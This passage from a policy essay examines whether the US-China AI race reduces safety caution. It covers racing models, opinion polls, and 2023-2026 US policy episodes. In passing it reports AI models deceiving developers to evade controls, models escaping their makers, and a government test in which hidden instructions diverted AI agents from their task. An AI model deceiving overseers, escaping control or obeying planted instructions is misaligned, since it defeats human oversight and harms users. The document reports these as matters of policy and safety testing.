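Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

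Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by 10% a year and there is no danger. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off at the slower pace if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year. They may race anyway, because a firm that slows down alone loses profits to its rival.

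Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race if the risk is low enough, and that permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is high enough. In between, either racing or holding back can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. In that range, belief in a race is enough to start one. Arbel and Tokson make the same point without a model, calling the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

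People can also believe in competition and still want restraint. In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed that democracies build powerful AI quickly to stay ahead. In September 2026 he called for slowing its development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion from the 2013 paper about information. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Teams that choose only once can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much caution to give up, but teams that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that the rival is keeping to a slower pace. Repeated choice is closer to the real situation, since laboratories release new models several times a year.

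Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much racing increases the risk of catastrophe. In the scenario, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and continue until they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets one pace for all three, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

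Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories raced at that speed. The model therefore gives no evidence that a real race would take 18 months or be that dangerous. Its main contribution is to separate two reasons laboratories go too fast: they want the prize for arriving first, and they ignore most of the danger they create for one another. The prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The ignored danger explains the rest, so even laboratories with no interest in winning would go somewhat too fast.

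In Gan's model, slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year of that research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only mean living longer with dangerous systems.

Gan also finds that if all laboratories published every discovery immediately, they would slow to the common pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead. Gan admits that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private. The finding is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues, who studied teams that learn how capable their rivals are but not how to copy them.

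*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries whose decision to race depends on how much the winner gains over the loser. Each country can stop, which is completely safe, or race, with an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, a disaster is worth nothing, and racing against a country that has stopped raises the racing country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

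- If *W* is 0.3, racing is worth about 0.81 and stopping 0.85, so the country does better by stopping.
- If *W* is 0.8, racing is worth about 0.68 and stopping 0.60, so it does better by racing.

The dispute over decisive strategic advantage is largely about the size of *W*. People who expect the winner to dominate the world have a selfish reason to race even against a rival that has stopped, while people who expect the loser to catch up have no such reason.

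All of these results rest on simple assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, lists among its limitations that the players are identical and cannot change the rate at which safety research progresses. More fundamentally, the modellers assume that moving faster reduces safety and that the players make calculated choices. They can show that a race gives people a reason to be less careful, but finding out whether people act on that reason requires observing them.

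### What people say when they read about a race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran an experiment on the race argument as part of *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. Three of the four groups, each of about 500 people, then read additional text.

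Participants next said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some advantages. *Appendix B* of the survey report gives the wording and the answers, weighted to represent the population.

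| Additional text | Agreed to invest more | Agreed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| China may win, so America should spend much more | 48% | 46% |
| Racing could cause catastrophic accidents, with a warning from Elon Musk | 46% | 50% |
| The same dangers, with Stephen Hawking's hope that AI can be used for good | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist text did not increase support for military AI. Only the text with Musk's warning had a clear effect. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, reports that this text decreased agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share of people who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%. On a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, the average among people with an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, and the 27% probably describes a change in a similar average. The report's *Executive summary*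 says only that information about the risks "slightly decreases" support.

This experiment provides little evidence on whether believing in a race reduces caution. Even the comparison group had just read that a race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe compared different arguments about a race, not people who believed in one with people who didn't. They also asked about military spending and cooperation, and a person can favour both and still want strict safety rules. Participants saw little conflict between spending and cooperation. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the people who most wanted one policy always least wanted the other, and it was only −0.12 among those who had read Musk's warning, according to *Appendix C*.

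More recent polls have measured support for caution directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Most preferred stricter rules for AI even if this meant giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it, even with that trade-off. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

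Taken together, the Change Research and Pew Research Center polls suggest that many Americans can believe they are losing a race and still want stricter rules. In Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many people thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. Some 43% called it extremely or very important that their country lead the world. But Change Research presented the trade-off to every respondent, with no comparison group that heard nothing about China, so mentioning China could still have lowered support for regulation.

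People's poll answers about China may also have little to do with how they behave. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that after DeepSeek released R1, its chat app became the most downloaded in both main American app stores.

The people who decide how long a laboratory tests a model may think differently from the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Few of them can have been officials or AI developers, so this is only weak evidence of what those decision-makers think.

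Some officials openly link the race to accepting more risk. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth explicitly accepted more danger for the sake of speed. Belief in a race may have led him to do so, or he might have wanted speed anyway and found the race a convenient reason. Models and opinion polls can't show which explanation is right. That would take a decision that changed when the decision-maker's belief about China changed and little else did.

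### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI.

The risk of losing is the weakest reason Rendall and colleagues give against racing. A country can also fall behind by not racing, and fear of losing usually makes people race harder. The risk counts against racing only if China is not yet racing and American efforts would provoke it to start. Rendall and colleagues believe this, but the evidence about China's intentions is disputed.

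Their argument about war is stronger. Governments can count missiles, but they cannot reliably measure what an AI system could do in a conflict, so both sides might expect to win. Each might also hand more military decisions to machines to react faster. And a country that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before the gap grew too large. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. They reply that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. The comparison is imperfect, because people in 1962 already knew what a missile could do.

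Only the third risk, loss of control, bears directly on caution. A race leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. It also gives the most influence to whoever worries least. If ten laboratories each consider launching a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one launches it is about 65%. This "unilateralist's curse" does not require a race, but a race makes it worse by giving each laboratory a reason to settle its doubts in favour of launching.

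Rivals sometimes cooperate on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of a bomb, and today's AI rivals should feel the same way about a superintelligence. The locks were easy to share because they did not make Soviet weapons more powerful. Some alignment research is harder to share because an AI that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to an army.

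### Spending a lead on safety

The best reply to Rendall and colleagues is that a country needs a lead to be careful, which is how Aschenbrenner defended racing on safety grounds. A laboratory one month ahead of its nearest rival can delay a launch by only a month before it loses first place. With a year's lead, it could spend most of the year on safety.

The models give some support to the idea that a lead can improve safety. When teams know each other's positions, the leader in the 2013 model chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, so the winner is safer when its lead (Δ) is wider. By Gan's numbers, even a fairly short delay could matter a great deal. Following the AI Futures Project's scenario, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. By the same arithmetic, a pause of nine months, the high end of recent estimates of China's lag, would cut the risk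 to just under 50%. This assumes that the United States uses its whole lead before the most dangerous stage, and that safety researchers know how to use the time.

A lot has to go right before that point. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven challenges for a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes, including staying ahead, avoiding war, keeping the technology from terrorists, preventing a power grab at home and solving alignment. A government with an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge would meet all seven less than half the time. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, so they had reason to look for difficulties. But they rate the danger of losing control just as high if governments leave AI companies mostly alone. Aschenbrenner can fairly say that giving up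 a national race would not by itself make anyone careful, because the companies would go on racing each other.

The hardest part may be deciding to use the lead for safety. A government that has raced because it fears a Chinese victory will find it difficult to stop while China catches up, and it can never be sure how large its lead is. In the 2013 formula, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. When Aschenbrenner argued for building a lead, he warned that the free world's survival was at stake. The more firmly officials believe that, the less of the lead they are likely to give up for safety.

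## What the race argument did to safety policy, 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and June 2026, the American government required AI companies to report their safety tests, dropped the requirement, and then asked them to submit new models for inspection before release. Officials talked about China throughout, so fear of China cannot by itself explain why policy reversed twice. Party politics, lobbying and the abilities of particular models also mattered.

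These decisions concern misuse and poor reliability as well as loss of control, and officials treated the three dangers differently. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, such as breaking into a bank's computers or designing a virus. Poor reliability means that a system does its job badly, for instance by mistaking a bus for a tank.

### A safety rule based on a defence law

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about plans to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was probably more than any model had needed by then. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their tests for dangerous abilities had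 found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

The order's list of dangerous abilities included helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The reports therefore had to cover loss of control as well as misuse. Some of Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first, but these rules did nothing to speed up American companies. National-security framing led to a duty to test because the only law available was a defence law.

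President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Domestic politics explains the decision better than competition with China does. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in mid-2024, complaining that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek's R1 came out on the day of the repeal, so alarm about it cannot have been the cause. Trump did come close to a race argument when he described safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also told his agencies to draw up a plan to sustain American dominance in AI.

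### California's veto and its second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected to its design, saying that it judged models by size and cost and so would miss a small model used somewhere dangerous and burden a large one doing something harmless. OpenAI did use the race argument against the bill, writing that AI's importance for American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead. Other opponents worried about lawsuits and the effect on developers who give their models away.

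A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The companies' objections to cost and liability fit both outcomes, since SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability. Fear of China fits less well, because it had grown in America by then, and if it had stopped SB 1047 it should also have stopped SB 53.

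### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models with their developers' agreement. Both governments had renamed their institutes by mid-2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Kyle did not present the change as a response to China, and the government more likely wanted economic growth and good relations with Trump. The new name is also weak evidence that the institute had lost interest in loss of control, because in July 2025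 it announced £15 million for alignment research.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He still told the centre to keep testing models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new job of assessing rival countries' AI systems.

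The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek that September. Its staff gave AI agents an ordinary task and hid instructions in the material to divert them from the task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. Competition with China prompted this useful safety finding, but the comparison shows only that the American models are safer than DeepSeek's, not whether they are safe enough.

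### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, and openly justified its policies by the need to win the race. The plan told agencies to look for rules that slowed AI down, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it certain federal money. It also told the government's standards body to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Those three subjects have little to do with the speed of research, so the race argument was also being used to justify some ordinary partisan aims.

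The same plan called for more testing of leading models for cyber and biological dangers, and for data centres secure enough to resist foreign spies. It recommended that federally funded laboratories order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also proposed a DARPA-led programme to study how AI models work inside, how to control them and how to make them resist attack. The stated reason was that nobody can safely rely on a poorly understood system in defence, where lives are at stake. The military need for dependable machines had therefore led to a proposal for research on control, but the proposal did not commit any money.

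The clearest attempt to use the race argument against safety rules came in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The law professor Gilad Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters said the United States would lose the arms race to China without the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many Republicans wanted states to be able to protect children and artists, and the race argument did not persuade them. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries.

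### Government review before release

The administration's own policy then moved some way back towards Biden's. The White House reportedly postponed an order on AI oversight in May 2026, but Trump signed one on 2 June. If concern about China caused the postponement, it delayed an order by a few weeks at most.

The June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a sharp change of direction. The review concentrates on models good at cyberattacks, which officials are to measure against classified benchmarks (Mullick, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, 2026). It is voluntary, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for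 Frontier Models*, 2026). An official has since said that the arrangements for sharing models are complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

The timing suggests that officials changed their minds because of the security flaws Mythos Preview found, which Anthropic had announced in April. China was part of the worry, but criminals could also exploit such a model. The danger was specific, and it was easy to see how it threatened the state.

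Later that June the government went further than its order allowed. It banned two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. Garekar explains that the White House had to use export-control law because the country has no law on AI safety. The ban shows that the race argument did not always win, since the government held back the products of a leading American company. It probably also put pressure on companies to cooperate with the voluntary review, because they now know that the government may ban a model that worries officials.

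According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers, but it stalled. Such an organisation is run by the industry itself, usually under government supervision.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also asked democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

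Trump refused the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China, adding, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He also said that winning would itself help with the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Of all the episodes, the events of that weekend are the closest to a clear case of the race argument defeating a safety proposal.

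But Trump also said that people were raising dangers "that won't happen", and on 14 September he called the warnings a hoax. Someone who believes that would have no reason to slow AI down even if China had no AI, so his remarks don't show that he would have accepted a slowdown without a Chinese rival.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, agreed that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but then said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. He treated this competition as a reason for restraint in regulating AI, though he did not reject rules. He proposed a meeting with industry leaders and called the matter a top priority for Congress.

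### Talking to the rival

While Trump was refusing to slow down, his officials were discussing AI safety with China. Trump had visited Beijing in May, and Xi Jinping was due in Washington in late September. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Experts told Lim and Kok that the countries could cooperate where both are vulnerable, as in cybersecurity, even though they mistrust each other and Americans accuse Chinese companies of stealing American AI.

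The leaders approved a channel for such incidents that week, along with regular talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese government's version of the announcement says only "AI". Despite the White House's name for the talks, the two countries had not agreed to discuss machines more capable than any human, though the talks could cover them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, where the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

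Bessent described more ambitious plans before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. He hoped to exchange standards for testing large models as well as warnings, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Shared standards would bear more directly on safety than warnings, which come after something has gone wrong, because models can be tested beforehand. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may have been sincere, but his call is weak evidence of how careful China would be if it were ahead, because a country that is slightly behind also gains if the leader slows down.

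After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more decisions, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or has ten seconds to press a button. Neither government has said how it would check that the other is complying.

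These talks count against the strong claim that racing rules out cooperation. Both governments kept competing, and both saw an advantage in hearing quickly about an accident. So far, though, they have not agreed to anything that would delay a model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic won a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms of use for national-security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion.

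In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using the company's Claude models in the department's systems created "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

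Hegseth's department applied two legal designations to Anthropic, which challenged them in separate courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The restrictions apply to the military and to contractors' work for it.

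The judges were deciding whether the law allowed the exclusion, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Those limits concern two of the three dangers. The ban on surveillance is meant to prevent misuse by the government itself. The ban on autonomous weapons is partly about reliability, since Amodei argued that current models were not dependable enough to choose targets on their own.

This national-security argument depended little on the race. A defence department could insist on deciding how to use what it buys even if no other country had AI. The race may have made Hegseth less patient, given his stated preference for speed over perfect alignment. But it cannot explain why he excluded one of the country's strongest AI developers from military work, since that would tend to slow the military's use of AI.

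### Are standards for military AI falling?

Khlaaf and West argue that the race argument is lowering the safety standards that American weapons have long had to meet. They blame AI companies and "AI safety" organisations, which they say invoke an arms race and speculative extinction risks to justify rapid military adoption. They also accuse these groups of borrowing terms from safety engineering and stripping them of their meaning. A "safety case", for example, was originally an evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and West think AI developers now apply such terms to general-purpose models whose uses nobody has specified.

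The older standards are demanding. The Pentagon's main guide to system safety, MIL-STD-882, ranks a hazard by how bad it would be and how likely it is. It suggests counting a failure as improbable only if its chance is below one in a million over an item's life. If a system completes *n* realistic trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3/*n*. Showing by testing alone that the chance is below one in a million would therefore take about three million realistic trials without a failure. Engineers normally avoid this by also examining the design and the code, but that works poorly for a neural network because nobody can read its billions of connection strengths like a program.

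A department in a hurry therefore has a strong incentive to relax the standard. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees the testing of new weapons to 46 staff, about half its previous size. He cited efficiency and faster delivery in his memorandum, and the cut affected every kind of weapon, so it would probably have happened without AI.

The argument that standards will fall is better supported than the argument that they already have. Khlaaf and West rely mainly on what people say, and they do not name a military AI system that entered service with a higher failure rate than its predecessor was allowed. They may still be right that standards have fallen, since the armed forces seldom publish such figures.

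The Anthropic dispute complicates their account of who is responsible. The company loosened its terms for national-security customers and took the Pentagon's money, much as they would predict. But when the government pressed it to drop its limit on autonomous weapons, it gave up that business instead. They also argue that an unreliable or easily hijacked AI system is a weakness that China could exploit, which supporters of the race should find hard to dismiss. By that reasoning, careful testing is part of winning the race.

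### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this belief has become the dominant approach to AI policy and that it rests on three false promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. He accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation achieves it.

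His evidence on whether leads last is that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The estimates from 2026 use different measures, but they also suggest a small, unstable lead that never quite disappears. That weakens the case for giving up much to extend it. But someone who expects AI to improve itself soon can answer that even a small lead may be decisive at the right moment.

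Abiri argues that clear rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. He says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" rather than killing the car industry. Government subsidies helped both companies too, so the example proves less than he suggests. How much a rule slows a company also depends heavily on what the rule requires. Suppose the best Chinese model is nine months behind. A 30-day review before release uses up about a ninth of that lead, and the delays do not add up from one model to the next, because the company can train its next model while officials examine the last. Amodei's proposal to slow development itself would use up far more of the lead. An official could sensibly reject the slowdown for fear of losing the race to China, but that fear is a poor reason to reject the review as well.

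Abiri is most persuasive on security. He argues that without oversight, AI will soon give hostile states better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually lead companies to release AGI they can't control. The June 2026 order suggests that the Trump administration came to agree with him about cyberattacks.

The order also shows that his account overstates how much safety oversight the government gave up. The government discarded rules on bias and misinformation and tried to block state regulation, but it kept or expanded tests for weapons and hacking. The word "mutually" is also doubtful, because since August 2023 China has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before release. These assessments mostly concern political content, but they are still regulation, and China has kept them while competing.

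### Why misuse gets the most attention

Misuse fits easily into a national-security frame. It involves an enemy, such as a foreign spy or a terrorist, and agencies already know how to look for one. They can also test for it with a clear question, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer. Worry about a rival can therefore lead to more testing and better protection of models. A company will guard its model's weights whether it fears Chinese theft or terrorists.

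National-security framing gives an army a reason to test its weapons, because it wants them to work, and a reason to skip some tests, because it wants them before its rival has them. Outside the military, the framing gives officials little reason to act on unreliable systems, such as a program that wrongly refuses people loans, because those errors do not help China.

Policies have addressed loss of control unevenly. Biden's order covered it explicitly, as does SB 53, and the Action Plan proposed research on it for military reasons. The June 2026 order concentrates on cyber abilities, which overlap with loss of control because a system that can break into computers is also better able to escape its makers. Inspecting a model before public release makes sense for misuse, where the danger begins when outsiders get access, but it comes too late if the model escapes while a company is still training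 it or using it privately.

Officials can fight misuse by restricting customers and foreigners, but to prevent loss of control they may have to delay their own country's developers, which the race argument warns against. In September, Trump refused a request to delay American developers.

### Companies change sides

In March 2025 OpenAI warned the administration about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told officials that their policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". Eighteen months later the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown.

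David Sacks, who had led Trump's AI policy, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would keep out newer rivals. He also noted that they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Those suspicions are fair, since the companies' earlier warnings about China served their interests too. Sacks then told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, which ignores that a company slowing down alone loses ground to its rivals.

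OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed to measure ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

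Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published his company's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. That can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

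The proposal still marks a change in how OpenAI talks about the race, since the company once cited Chinese competition as a reason for fewer rules and now wants rivals to agree on a pace. But an agreement among American companies would not answer Trump's objection unless Chinese developers joined or the limits were well above anything those developers could build.

### What a new Congress can do

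Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The AI issues in many campaigns were data centres, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, and that campaign groups favouring safety did well while the industry's did poorly. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which Congress can pursue without anyone else's approval.

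A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. He might sign one on cyberattacks or biological weapons, since his Action Plan already deals with both and his order deals with cyberattacks. A bill that could delay training would face the objection he made in September. Voters' concerns may also lead Congress to legislate on chatbots for children or electricity prices instead, which would do little about loss of control.

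The change of majority in Congress offers a better test of the race argument's influence than most of the decisions since 2023. Between October 2026 and February 2027, control of Congress will change, but the gap between Chinese and American models will stay about the same. If bills that stalled before the election then pass, the race argument was probably weaker than its users made it sound, and the old majority probably had other reasons for holding them back.

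## What the Cold War record predicts, and how the predictions fare

The history of military funding for AI suggests five predictions about the current race with China. A prediction is borne out if the events of 2025 and 2026 fit it, contradicted if they don't, and untested if the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

### The race argument will persist because it persuades, even if its users doubt it

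The main evidence for this prediction is Strategic Computing, a programme on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 in the hope of building intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) reports that many of the programme's veterans thought better chips and computer designs were reason enough to start it. But DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked it to President Reagan's military buildup and to worries in Congress about Japan. The 1962 scare over Soviet cybernetics is evidence against the prediction, because the argument behind it lost its force once a panel of scientists examined it.

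The argument has persisted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes two senators at a hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China". Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the campaign group Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". When President Trump postponed his order on AI oversight in May 2026, he told reporters that he did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

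National-security framing persuades some audiences much better than others. The Senate almost unanimously rejected the ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters had invoked China. In all seven countries surveyed for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people preferred safety to innovation, and on average they preferred international rules to national ones.

The arms-race metaphor may have survived more because it is flexible than because it is persuasive. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that people declare an arms race to demand more spending, to criticise whoever is in office or to ask for protection against the risks. Anthropic and Nvidia have used the race to defend opposite policies on chips, so if one policy fails, the other side can still use the argument. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by critics of the metaphor.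 According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors worry less about whether the metaphor is accurate than about whether it will become self-fulfilling.

The argument has persisted, as predicted, but whether the people who use it doubt it is untested. Rendall and colleagues think some of them probably believe their own warnings while others may be exaggerating on purpose, and it would take private records to tell which.

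### Money will move to tasks with a score or a military customer

In May 1983, DARPA's draft plan for Strategic Computing treated military uses as a possible benefit of broad research. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) reports that Congress wanted concrete goals and milestones, and that Cooper thought the draft said too little about military uses to win the money. The subtitle of the published version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), included the technology's application to "Critical Problems in Defense". Machine vision research now had to serve a driverless vehicle, and speech research had to serve an assistant for pilots. ARPA's grants of the 1960s are the obvious case against the prediction, since they came with few specific objectives.

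Government spending today fits the prediction well. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth $200 million, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $10 million. Ferguson notes that a senior researcher at a top laboratory may earn more than the center's entire budget. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first warfighting force", but the Action Plan had proposed research on controlling AI without committing any money to it.

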